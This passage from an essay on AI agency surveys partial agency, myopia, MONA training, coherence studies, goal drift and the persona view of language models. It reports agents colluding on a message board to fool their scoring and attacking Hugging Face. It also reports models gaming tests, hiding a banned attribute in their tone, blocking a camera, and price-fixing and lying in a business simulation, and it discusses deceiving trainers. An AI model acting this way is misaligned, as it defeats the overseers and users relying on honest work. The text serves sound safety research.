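What a model writes in its reasoning may not be what drives it. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and their records missed a small part of the activity. But the behaviour of the agents under investigation was consistent with their written reasoning. METR estimates that, from the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the message board went into joint projects to fool the scoring.

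The incident is also relevant to Soares's claims. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were mistakenly made impossible. They still kept trying to get a passing score, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for but not the same. We can't tell from one incident how common this is, especially since most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent".

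Treating the model, the instance or the group as the agent explains different things. The model's persistence helps explain why so many instances kept trying, but not why only about 1,200 of tens of thousands found each other, or which of them did what. An instance's task and the messages it had read explain much of its behaviour. But some instances put their own results at risk, which would be odd if each one's only goal had been to pass its own task. It makes more sense if they shared a goal, as Bengio and colleagues suggest copies might, or if the group had one.

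If the group is the agent, we should also expect its work to continue when individual members stop. The agent that set up the main message board handed its research to another with a larger budget, which is some evidence for this, but the group was active for only about five days. List and Pettit would probably also ask whether the group could settle disagreements and hold a consistent view. The VETO signal suggests that it had at least a crude way of doing so, but a crowd of people can coordinate for a few days without becoming an agent.

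Isolation was supposed to limit what each of these agents could do. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting what AI systems can do as one way to make them less dangerous. Once the agents could communicate, they could help each other, and the group was no longer bound by the limits on a single instance. Bengio and colleagues warn of a similar danger, that even AI systems with narrow abilities might collude.

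## Pursuing a goal through some effects and ignoring others

A system can have every capacity an agent needs and still use only some of its influence over an outcome. Abram Demski (2019) called this pattern "partial agency" in a series of forum posts with that title. The term could also describe a system that lacks a capacity such as planning, so a narrower one is useful. In *one-directional optimisation*, a system improves an outcome through some of its effects and treats the others as if they were fixed.

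Suppose two neighbours sweep each other's doorsteps. One spends a fraction x of her Saturday sweeping the other's doorstep, and he spends a fraction y of his Saturday sweeping hers. She loses x from the work she does and gains 2y from the work he does, so her payoff is −x + 2y. He always does exactly as much as she does, so y = x.

- If she treats y as fixed, sweeping is a pure cost to her whatever y is, so she chooses x = 0. He then does nothing either, and her payoff is 0.
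- If she counts his response, her payoff is −x + 2x = x. She chooses x = 1 and gets 1.

The opening post, also called *Partial Agency*, starts from a formula for choices of the first kind:

a\* = argmax over a of f(a, a\*)

Here f is the payoff, a is any option she might consider, and a\* is the option she settles on and her neighbour responds to. When she compares options, she varies a but holds a\* fixed, although they are the same choice. In the example, f(a, a\*) = −a + 2a\*, and only a\* = 0 fits the formula. To count both effects, she would maximise f(a, a) instead.

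Programmers sometimes deliberately make a system ignore some of its effects. Training software calculates how the score would change if each adjustable number in a neural network rose slightly (this slope is called the gradient), then moves the number a little in the direction that improves the score. A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to leave one route of influence out of that calculation. If x and y are both 0.5, the full slope is −1 directly plus 2 through y, which equals 1, so x should rise. With a stop-gradient on y, the slope is −1, so the software lowers x to 0.4. This would raise the payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 if y stayed at 0.5, but y also falls to 0.4, so the payoff drops to 0.4. After four more steps of the same size, x and y are both zero.

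### Players, genes and episodes

In game theory, players are in a Nash equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Demski points out that this ignores a second effect of a player's strategy, which is that the others may know it and react.

In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head toward each other. A driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each goes straight 10% of the time and gets −0.1 on average. If one driver goes straight 11% of the time and the other knows it, the other does best to swerve every time, and the first driver's average rises to 0.11. Going straight every time would raise it to 1. But two drivers who both commit to going straight will crash, so counting more of one's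 effects doesn't always help.

Evolution also works in one direction, according to Demski. Natural selection favours a gene that outcompetes its rivals in the current population, even though its spread changes that population. A gene that reduces others' reproduction can spread as readily as one that increases its carriers' own, and could in principle drive the species to extinction.

In reinforcement learning, developers often divide training into episodes and reset the environment after each one, so an action gets credit only for rewards in its own episode. A robot that practises cleaning a room for an hour at a time gets no credit for leaving the broom where it will be handy in the next session.

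Demski's list also includes a machine that doesn't try to influence whether people press its off button. Some researchers want to add such limits, while others want to remove limits so that agents like the two neighbours can cooperate. Demski had expected agents to outgrow these limits because they could do better without them. He became less sure when he noticed that the limits are common in nature and that people sometimes want them.

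### A predictor that leaves the world alone

Prediction is his main example of a case where people want a limit. When a forecast is wrong, a good forecaster changes it and doesn't try to change the world to match. Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine that is supposed to forecast accurately but could do so by making its forecasts come true. The election forecast that Bengio and colleagues wanted to guard against could do the same.

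Suppose such a machine publishes the probability p that a bank's customers will all try to withdraw their money. The forecast frightens them, so the true probability of a run on the bank is 0.1 + 0.8p. The machine's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the result, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0.

| Forecast | True probability of a run | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
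| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast matches the true probability. A machine that treats the risk of a run as fixed will keep adjusting its forecast towards the frequency of runs until it reaches 50%. If the machine also takes into account how its forecast affects that risk, it will forecast 0% or 100%, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict than one that could go either way. These two forecasts have the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't favour the one that saves the bank.

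The problem is worse when people use forecasts to decide what to do. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers an expert who predicts what would happen under each available action. An expert who cares only about accuracy has an incentive to steer the decision-maker towards the action with the most predictable result. Hudson proposes having several experts compete, so that one gains only what another loses. This removes that incentive, presumably because a more predictable result helps all of them equally.

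Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that prediction belongs on Demski's list. He argued that people want accurate beliefs because such beliefs help with other goals, so the distinction that matters is between means and ends. Demski accepted that accuracy is a means, but replied that this doesn't explain why people pursue it by changing their beliefs rather than the world. The reply seems fair, since the bank's forecaster could also be pursuing accuracy as a means to something else. Demski also conceded that his concept was "probably confused", and that it may be odd to call an agent partial just because it cares little about the future.

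### Myopia and one-directional optimisation

An agent that ignores effects beyond the present step or question is *myopic*. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had been using this word for the whole pattern. Demski argues in his opening post that a predictor's restraint is the same thing as myopia.

Wei Dai disagreed in the comments because he thought that training a model one question at a time might stop it from manipulating later questions, but not the current one. Suppose the training software stores the model's error as a number in the computer's memory, and the model comes to pursue a low number. It will answer questions well until it is capable enough to write an answer that triggers a bug and overwrites the number. Another commenter said this would be very surprising, because the goal requires a detailed picture of the computer and training should find simpler goals first.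 Wei Dai replied that simpler goals would score worse if the questions were varied enough and training lasted long enough.

Demski agreed that being myopic isn't equivalent to only fitting beliefs to the world. A predictor that only fits its beliefs to the world has to be myopic, but a myopic predictor may still steer the world. The bank example supports this, because a machine that optimizes only today's forecast can still gain by causing a bank run.

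He ran into the same difficulty in October 2019, when he tried to define myopia exactly. His definition gives each decision a set of weights on the rewards, and a purely myopic system values only the reward for the decision it is making. Weights that change from one decision to the next also make a system inconsistent over time. The reward for a self-fulfilling forecast comes from the same question, so a system that makes one can still be purely myopic under this definition.

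Hubinger concluded that a safe predictor needs a goal that concerns only its output, not what the output causes. Demski worried that this condition is too easy to satisfy, since anyone can turn a goal about the world into a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected results. Hubinger answered that the score must be calculated without using the output's consequences. That requirement rules out Demski's converted goals when somebody can read the calculation, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

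### Whether the limits last

Demski's argument that ordinary training produces myopia depends on which parts of a network get credit. Suppose a network could answer Monday's question in a way that makes Tuesday's easier, losing 1 point on Monday but gaining 10 on Tuesday. Training on Monday's question weakens the parts of the network that produced the lower-scoring answer, while training on Tuesday's strengthens the parts that answered the easier question. Even when the same parts do both, other parts can learn to answer Tuesday's easier question without taking the loss on Monday, and these "parasites" should eventually displace them.

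Shah instead explained the effect by noting that learning algorithms usually treat each example as an independent draw, so they can't represent one answer's influence on the next question. Demski liked this explanation at first but later decided it was a distraction, because the parasite argument also applies to an idealised predictor that makes no such assumption. This predictor weighs every possible theory by its simplicity and past accuracy. A theory that predicts less accurately now in order to make later events predictable will lose weight to one that predicts the later events equally well without the earlier loss of accuracy.

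One commenter argued that selection over many rounds would undo the limit. In an evolutionary algorithm, software keeps the models that perform best and makes altered copies of them. A model that made future rounds easier might therefore be more likely to survive. Demski objected that easier rounds would help every model in the population, including those that had done nothing to make them easier. The commenter withdrew the argument in November 2019.

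The objection works only if the models share a world. If each has its own simulated world, and developers keep whichever model earns the most over the whole run, a model that gives something up for a later benefit receives that benefit itself. Demski accepted that full optimisation is possible in a world people can simulate and restart, but said he was concerned with learning where nobody can restart. This exception matters for AI because developers can restart many of the software environments in which they train language model agents.

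Hubinger also objected that an agent that counts all its effects may be simpler than one that ignores some of them, so training might find it first. Such an agent could behave myopically during training while having longer-term aims. Demski granted that simple manipulators might be common in practice, but said his argument was about where training ends up if it runs long enough. Shah thought that a system that can reason, and is really trying to maximise something about the whole future, would work out that it should use all its influence. Demski answered that training can encourage one-directional optimisation as long as "the rules of the game remain intact", which a very capable system might not allow.

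*Open Problems in Myopia* describes how an agent could act unmyopically without changing its goals. Suppose an agent cares only about its own reward in this round. It can gain 1 by making another agent lose 2, but with probability s the two agents' actions will be swapped and it will lose 2 instead. Its expected gain is (1 − s) − 2s, which is negative if s is more than a third, so the agent will then refrain, as if it cared about the other agent. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure whether it is in training or in real use might deceive its trainers.

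### Testing short-sighted training

Researchers have also trained agents myopically on purpose, to try to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that take a single step, such as a chatbot flattering its user, from hacks whose several steps pay off only together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer seem to have attempted the second kind, since the break-in could help their scores only later.

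The team works at Google DeepMind, and its senior author is Shah, who in 2019 had suspected that limits of this kind would handicap powerful AI systems too much. An ordinary agent in reinforcement learning maximises its present reward plus the rewards it can expect later. Under MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), the later rewards drop out. An overseer judges how useful each step looks for the future and adds this judgement to the present reward:

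- ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The overseer must judge the step without seeing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

They compared the methods on three tasks. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods gave the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether rewards at the end also counted towards earlier steps.

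In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and then for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers trained the model ten times with each method. They had to prompt it to be a "bad programmer" at the start, because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much.

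In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model almost never mentioned nationality but scored higher than was possible without using it. It had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, but the MONA version's did not change.

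This result is weaker evidence about evading a monitor than it first appears, because in one experiment the model, with ordinary training, still hid the information in its tone even though the researchers had accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality. They suspect the model already tended to avoid talking about nationality.

The third task was a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode was supposed to end when the camera detected the first block going in, but the agent could put a block in front of the camera and then push both in. A myopic agent with accurate approval pushed in one block, as intended. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all,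 but even with very inaccurate approval there was some middle distance at which it did well without blocking the camera.

The method works only if the approval isn't based on results. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval. The hack returned, because the tone of the rewritten application influenced the frozen copy too.

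Both language model tasks had only two steps, so they are limited evidence about agents that work for hours. MONA can't prevent a hack that fits inside one step. In the coding task, the model could write a program that lists the expected answer to each test. Myopic training also doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained to predict only the next piece of text still write coherent paragraphs.

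MONA discourages good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, along with bad ones. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended closer monitoring instead of MONA.

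## Inconsistent goals and simulated characters

An agent trained with MONA still has a goal at each step, even though it ignores what comes later. Other systems fall short of full agency because their choices aren't consistent with any single goal, or because they only imitate an agent's behavior. Critics have raised both doubts about language models. The doubts are connected, because a model that plays many characters could look inconsistent even if each character had steady goals.

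### Why inconsistency counts against having a goal

*Coherence* is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of goals. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one she prefers. If she starts with tea, she will pay to swap it for juice, pay again for coffee, and pay a third time to get her tea back. No utilities could explain these choices, because tea would have to be worth more than coffee, coffee more than juice, and juice more than tea. So we can't predict what she will do by assuming she wants the best drink.

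As with the toy car, we could always invent a goal that fits her choices, such as by supposing that she values coffee differently when the alternative is juice. So calling goals coherent is informative only after we have decided what they may be about.

Incoherent behavior also suggests that something lacks a single goal, but it can still be an agent. A man who throws away his cigarettes every Monday and buys more every Tuesday acts as an agent on both days.

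### Ranking things by intelligence and coherence

A well-known argument about AI risk rests on the assumption that a very intelligent machine would also be very coherent, pursuing its goal so single-mindedly that even a slightly wrong goal could lead to disaster. The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this assumption in his blog post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He pointed out that people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they constantly undermine themselves.

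He tested the idea on people he knew with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions, with 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the 60 by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. He asked about coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains what the thing does, how well its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how free it is of self-undermining behaviour.

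One group tended to rank things as less coherent when the other group ranked them as more intelligent. This was true separately for living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. The models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not have been answering the same question. His three wordings can also give different answers. For example, someone with a dozen unrelated hobbies doesn't fit a single simple goal, but her hobbies needn't interfere with one another. He also raises the possibility that a crow is as coherent as a sea anemone but does more things that we don't understand.

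Even if the raters were right, more intelligent machines wouldn't necessarily be less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. A system with an ability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective ability of 9, while one with an ability of 100 that applies 30% coherently has 30. In notes on the post, the forum writer Jakub argues that it would be more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Google, for example, is probably less coherent now than when it had ten employees, as one forum commenter remarked, but it can do far more.

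### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and *variance* is the part that changes:

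error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

For example, suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model picks B whenever it is wrong. If we measure error by squared differences, which is one of the versions the researchers tried, the numbers come out like this:

| Answers in 100 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 0 |
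| A 50 times, B 50 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 90 times, B 10 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

A score near 0 means the model keeps making the same mistake, as we might expect from a system pursuing the wrong goal. A score near 1 means its mistakes follow no pattern.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer to one question about disconnection in nearly every attempt.

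On every task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-average length were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for most of them, but this effect was much smaller.

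Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. Bias fell faster than variance with model size. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

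Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. With 32 answers, the variance falls to about 1/32 of what it was. But an agent can't repeat and average an action such as sending an email. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. As an important exception, they note that developers might train a model towards a badly chosen goal, which it might then pursue consistently.

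#### What the measurements say about goals

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper emphasises the results that suit its hypothesis, and that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

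Its other main objection is that "incoherence" has an unusual meaning here. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, while an extremely capable model could count as very incoherent if its rare failures were random. The table above supports this objection. In that simple case, error-incoherence equals the share of right answers, so the model that is right 90% of the time has the highest score.

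One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent, and that the effect of longer reasoning is their most robust finding. They seem right to be more confident about longer reasoning, because the comparison of attempts at the same question is hard to explain away, whereas the effect of size depends on the model, the task and the difficulty.

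The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that we shouldn't expect a language model to become an optimiser without considerable effort. A language model is a system that moves from one state to the next, and almost none of the possible systems of that kind optimise anything. The critical post replies that almost none of those systems produce grammatical English either. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are putting considerable effort into producing models that can finish long tasks.

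We can also learn less about goals from these measurements than the names "bias" and "variance" might suggest. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a false belief about chemistry rather than a hidden aim. A model that did have a hidden aim might pursue it by a different route each time, and some of these deliberate changes would look random if the researchers compared which software tests it passed. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can show about hidden goals.

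### Consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It tests whether one utility function could account for a model's choices across many scenarios, including whether the model's preferences follow the expected-utility rule. It reports that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, and describes "emergent value systems" that developers never explicitly programmed.

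The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. *Utility Engineering* measures whether a model's stated preferences agree with one another. Hägele and colleagues measure whether a model makes the same mistakes each time it attempts a task. Similarly, a person can hold consistent political opinions and still make a different mistake each time she files her taxes.

A consistent ranking shows that a model isn't answering at random, since random choices would often be circular, like the woman's choice of drinks. But it doesn't show that the model is planning, because a simple habit, such as choosing whichever outcome sounds kinder, would also produce a consistent ranking. Stated preferences also may not affect what a model does when it has tools. *Utility Engineering* contrasts having a value system with merely parroting opinions, and consistency doesn't show which of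 these a model is doing. A good novelist could answer hundreds of questions consistently as a miser without becoming miserly herself.

### Goals that change during a task

A system's choices may be consistent at any one moment but change over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define *goal drift* as an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. They exposed language model agents to competing goals, or had them first pursue another goal as a means to the original one. They then measured how far the agents' choices departed from a neutral baseline.

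All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure, but some kept to their goals much better than others. One possible cause is that agents seemed to become more prone to matching patterns as the record of their past actions grew longer. An agent that has taken the same kind of action fifty times may take it again because the record makes it the obvious next step, even if the action no longer serves the goal, much as the overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

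If this explanation is right, drift comes largely from the text in the model's context, not from a change in the model itself. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the earlier study's software, also says that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goal. It mentions Vending-Bench, a simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson (2025) in which models manage a vending machine business. Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over very long runs.

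Newer models don't always have this problem. In a simulation from around the beginning of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It kept track of that goal, but the way it pursued it was worrying. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs.

### The model as a player of characters

Inconsistent behaviour may also come from a model playing different characters. The writer known as Janus argued in 2022 that a language model is best understood as a simulator that can produce many characters, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described chatbot behaviour as role play.

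In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Keeping track of what a story's characters believe and want helps it predict how the story continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Linda, who asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to take into account that David wants the job, but this doesn't mean that the model wants it.

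In *post-training*, developers adjust the model so that it responds to users as they would like. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think this mostly refines one character, which they call the Assistant. On their account, someone talking to Claude is mainly dealing with this character, and it makes sense to ask what the character wants even if it makes no sense to ask what the model wants.

This view could reconcile some of the findings about coherence. A model that plays a miser in one conversation and a saint in another has no consistent preferences, though each character may be consistent. If so, a model's answers should agree more within a conversation than between conversations that call for different characters. Hägele and colleagues didn't test this, since they compared separate attempts at the same task.

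Models sometimes contradict themselves within a single answer. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was true, replied that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true. Few people would do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to combine incompatible ideas about the Assistant, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. This is possible, but an explanation that can account for any lapse as a bad performance is hard to test. Stronger evidence has to come from cases where the theory predicts something surprising.

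### The model, the character or neither

If an AI system behaves like an agent, the agent might be the model, the character or nothing at all.

Some people picture the model as an alien creature wearing a mask, often a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from the stories of H. P. Lovecraft. On this view, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them. Knowing the Assistant's personality would then not be enough to predict what the system does, especially in situations unlike those in training. Signs of the model's goals should also appear when it writes something other than the Assistant's replies.

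If the agent is the *character*, the model is more like an operating system that the character runs on. The model should then behave as someone with the Assistant's personality would, even in unfamiliar situations. Training that changes one habit should also change whatever else tends to go with that habit in people. When the model writes as someone other than the Assistant, it should show only that character's goals.

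People who think *neither* is an agent regard the character as a fiction. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats a chatbot's output as make-believe. This view is hard to distinguish from the previous one by experiment, since readers can often predict what Sherlock Holmes will do without thinking he exists.

#### Evidence for the character

Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the code was about either. Marks and colleagues argue that a person who would sabotage a customer's program without being asked is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general. They also point out that the effect disappears if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, as we would expect if they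 are right, because doing what the customer asked is no sign of malice.

One team found related evidence inside a version of GPT-4o that had turned malicious in this way. A pattern of internal activity controlled the effect, and the same pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Another team found a direction in models' internal activity that represents how much a model is behaving like the Assistant. This direction existed before post-training, when it seems to have represented helpful, professional people.

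These findings make it unlikely that post-training builds the Assistant from scratch. But Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

#### Evidence that complicates it

In another experiment, Marks and colleagues tested what a model writes when it isn't speaking as the Assistant. They gave it a message from a user who plans to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the user will give the Assistant a probability problem about dice, a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually prefers. If it lands tails, the user will ask the Assistant how best to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model continues it.

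The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The pre-trained model, before it was trained to act as the Assistant, gave each result a probability of about 50%.

A user reporting a coin toss has no reason to favour heads, so the Assistant's preferences have somehow affected text in another person's voice. Someone who thinks the model has its own goals can say that it has adopted the Assistant's preferences. But Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. They don't think such observations strongly favour any of the views. The model's tendency is also far from a plan, since it changed only how likely the model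 was to write "heads" and would not have affected a real coin.

Other results are evidence against the idea that a model has a single hidden purpose. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. If the model had steady goals of its own, we might expect to see more signs of them in cases like this.

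#### Goals that belong to no character

There are also possibilities between the mask and the operating system. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice as a liar, or it might play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened there, so neither character lies, but the system as a whole misleads the user.

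Something similar could happen with goals. A simple mechanism might keep choosing whichever character held the user's attention longest, even though none of the characters was trying to hold it. This resembles the video program that Crook described, which chooses clips instead of characters. Studying any one character's beliefs and desires wouldn't reveal the goal of holding attention. An experimenter might find it by changing what holds users' attention and seeing whether the choice of characters changes too.

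Post-training could also produce goals that have nothing to do with characters. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level starting from random parameters, so their goal-directed behaviour can't have come from imitating people in documents. Marks and colleagues accept that much more training by trial and error could give language models such goals too. They haven't noticed their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when companies greatly increased this training, but they haven't measured this.

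### Whether a character can last

Even if the character is the agent, it may not persist from one reply to the next. A data centre in Vancouver may produce one reply in a conversation and a data centre in Virginia the next, with only the text of the conversation connecting them. For this reason, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) argues that the lasting companion people think they are talking to is an illusion.

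In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers accepts that the hardware changes but draws a different conclusion. He thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation and its memory, not to the model or any particular machine. He describes such entities as "at least quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief, whether or not it really does. The prefix helps separate questions of prediction from questions about minds, but it leaves open whether the thread is an agent. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and neglects phenomenology, or what the exchange is like as an experience.

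In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) go further and argue that characters plausibly have beliefs, desires and intentions. They reply to Birch that he looks for the character inside the model, when it arises in the exchange between model and user and can therefore survive a change of machine. Following Dennett, they hold that a character has a mind if attributing one to it is the best way to predict how the conversation will go. Wilson, the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in the film *Cast Away*, doesn't meet this standard, because a ball is easy to predict without attributing beliefs to it.

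Keeling and Street also discuss two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, a game of shared storytelling. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a long-winded bard. We can predict much of the game by asking what the queen and the bard want. But Keeling and Street deny that either character has a mind, because we can predict the game better by attributing minds only to Roberta and Callum.

If a language model had goals of its own and merely played the Assistant, it would be in Roberta's position, and by Keeling and Street's own reasoning the Assistant would have no separate mind. They argue against this interpretation, but whether they are right depends largely on the kind of evidence that Marks and colleagues are still collecting. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a more modest case for attributing beliefs and desires to language models at all. It argues that our ordinary habit of doing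 so gives us some reason to attribute these states, which other evidence could override, but that we should be more cautious about consciousness.

### Played goals with real consequences

Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, puts "merely" in quotation marks when asking whether chatbots are merely playing a role. The word is harder to defend when the model has tools, because its outputs can then have real effects. An actor who plays a thief gives the stolen prop back after the show. But when a language model agent writes a command to transfer money from a customer's bank account, the software around it makes the transfer, and the customer loses the money whether or not the agent was only playing a role.

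A human actor's played goal differs from a real one mostly because the actor also wants other things. A man playing Hamlet will stop if the theatre catches fire, because he wants to live more than he wants to finish the scene. But if the model is only an operating system running the character, there is no actor whose other wishes could interrupt the performance. The character's goal could then be less restrained than one played by a human actor, because only the character's own scruples and the limits people place on the system would restrain it.

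A goal that a model is only acting out may still be more fragile than a real one, and experiments can test this. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model finished the sentence with "making paperclips", which is what machines do in a famous thought experiment about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's training rewarded making paperclips. The opening words prompted the goal, and the rest of the answer was harmless. To test whether such a goal affects more than what the model says, a researcher could remove those words, give the model tools, and see whether it still tried to obtain wire for paperclips.

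If the goal disappears when the wording of the prompt changes, describing it as role play helps us predict what the model will do. If the model keeps pursuing the goal under many different wordings and finds ways around obstacles, it has the goal in Soares and Dennett's sense. A realist could still deny that the model has a desire, but she would have to expect it to send the same emails and make the same purchases and transfers.

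## How hard the separate capacities have been to obtain

A lizard can keep after an insect until it catches one, while language model agents are still uneven at seeing a long task through. Yet the same agents know more law and chemistry than almost any person. Anyone guessing which capacities machines will gain next may want to know how hard each has been to obtain so far, but "hard" can mean at least four things:

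- *Late to evolve*: it appeared only recently in the history of life.
- *Costly to train*: it takes a great deal of computing power or data.
- *Slow to become reliable*: systems can do it sometimes long before they can do it nearly always.
- *Not achieved by any known method*: nobody has built a system that does it.

A single capacity can be hard to obtain by one measure and easy by another. Planning at chess appeared very late in evolution, since humans are the only animals that play chess. It also took a lot of hardware to train in AlphaZero, for which DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games in 2017. But it became reliable quickly. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest existing programs, after about four hours of training, and the method is public.

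The last kind of difficulty is the easiest to misjudge, since a missing capacity may be one that nobody knows how to build or one that nobody has wanted enough to try building.

### From lizards to people

*The Evolution of Agency* (2022), by the psychologist Michael Tomasello, gives the fullest recent account of how agency evolved. He thinks natural selection can't prepare an animal for everything it might meet, so some animals evolved to work by feedback control. They pursue a goal, decide how best to reach it in the present situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. Spinuzzi (2023) quotes his claim that agency marks "the dividing line between biological and psychological approaches to behavior".

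Tomasello describes four stages leading to human beings, each with more complex planning and control than the one before. *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, by emptywheel, lists the living animals Tomasello uses as models for these stages.

| Stage | First found in | Living model | What it adds |
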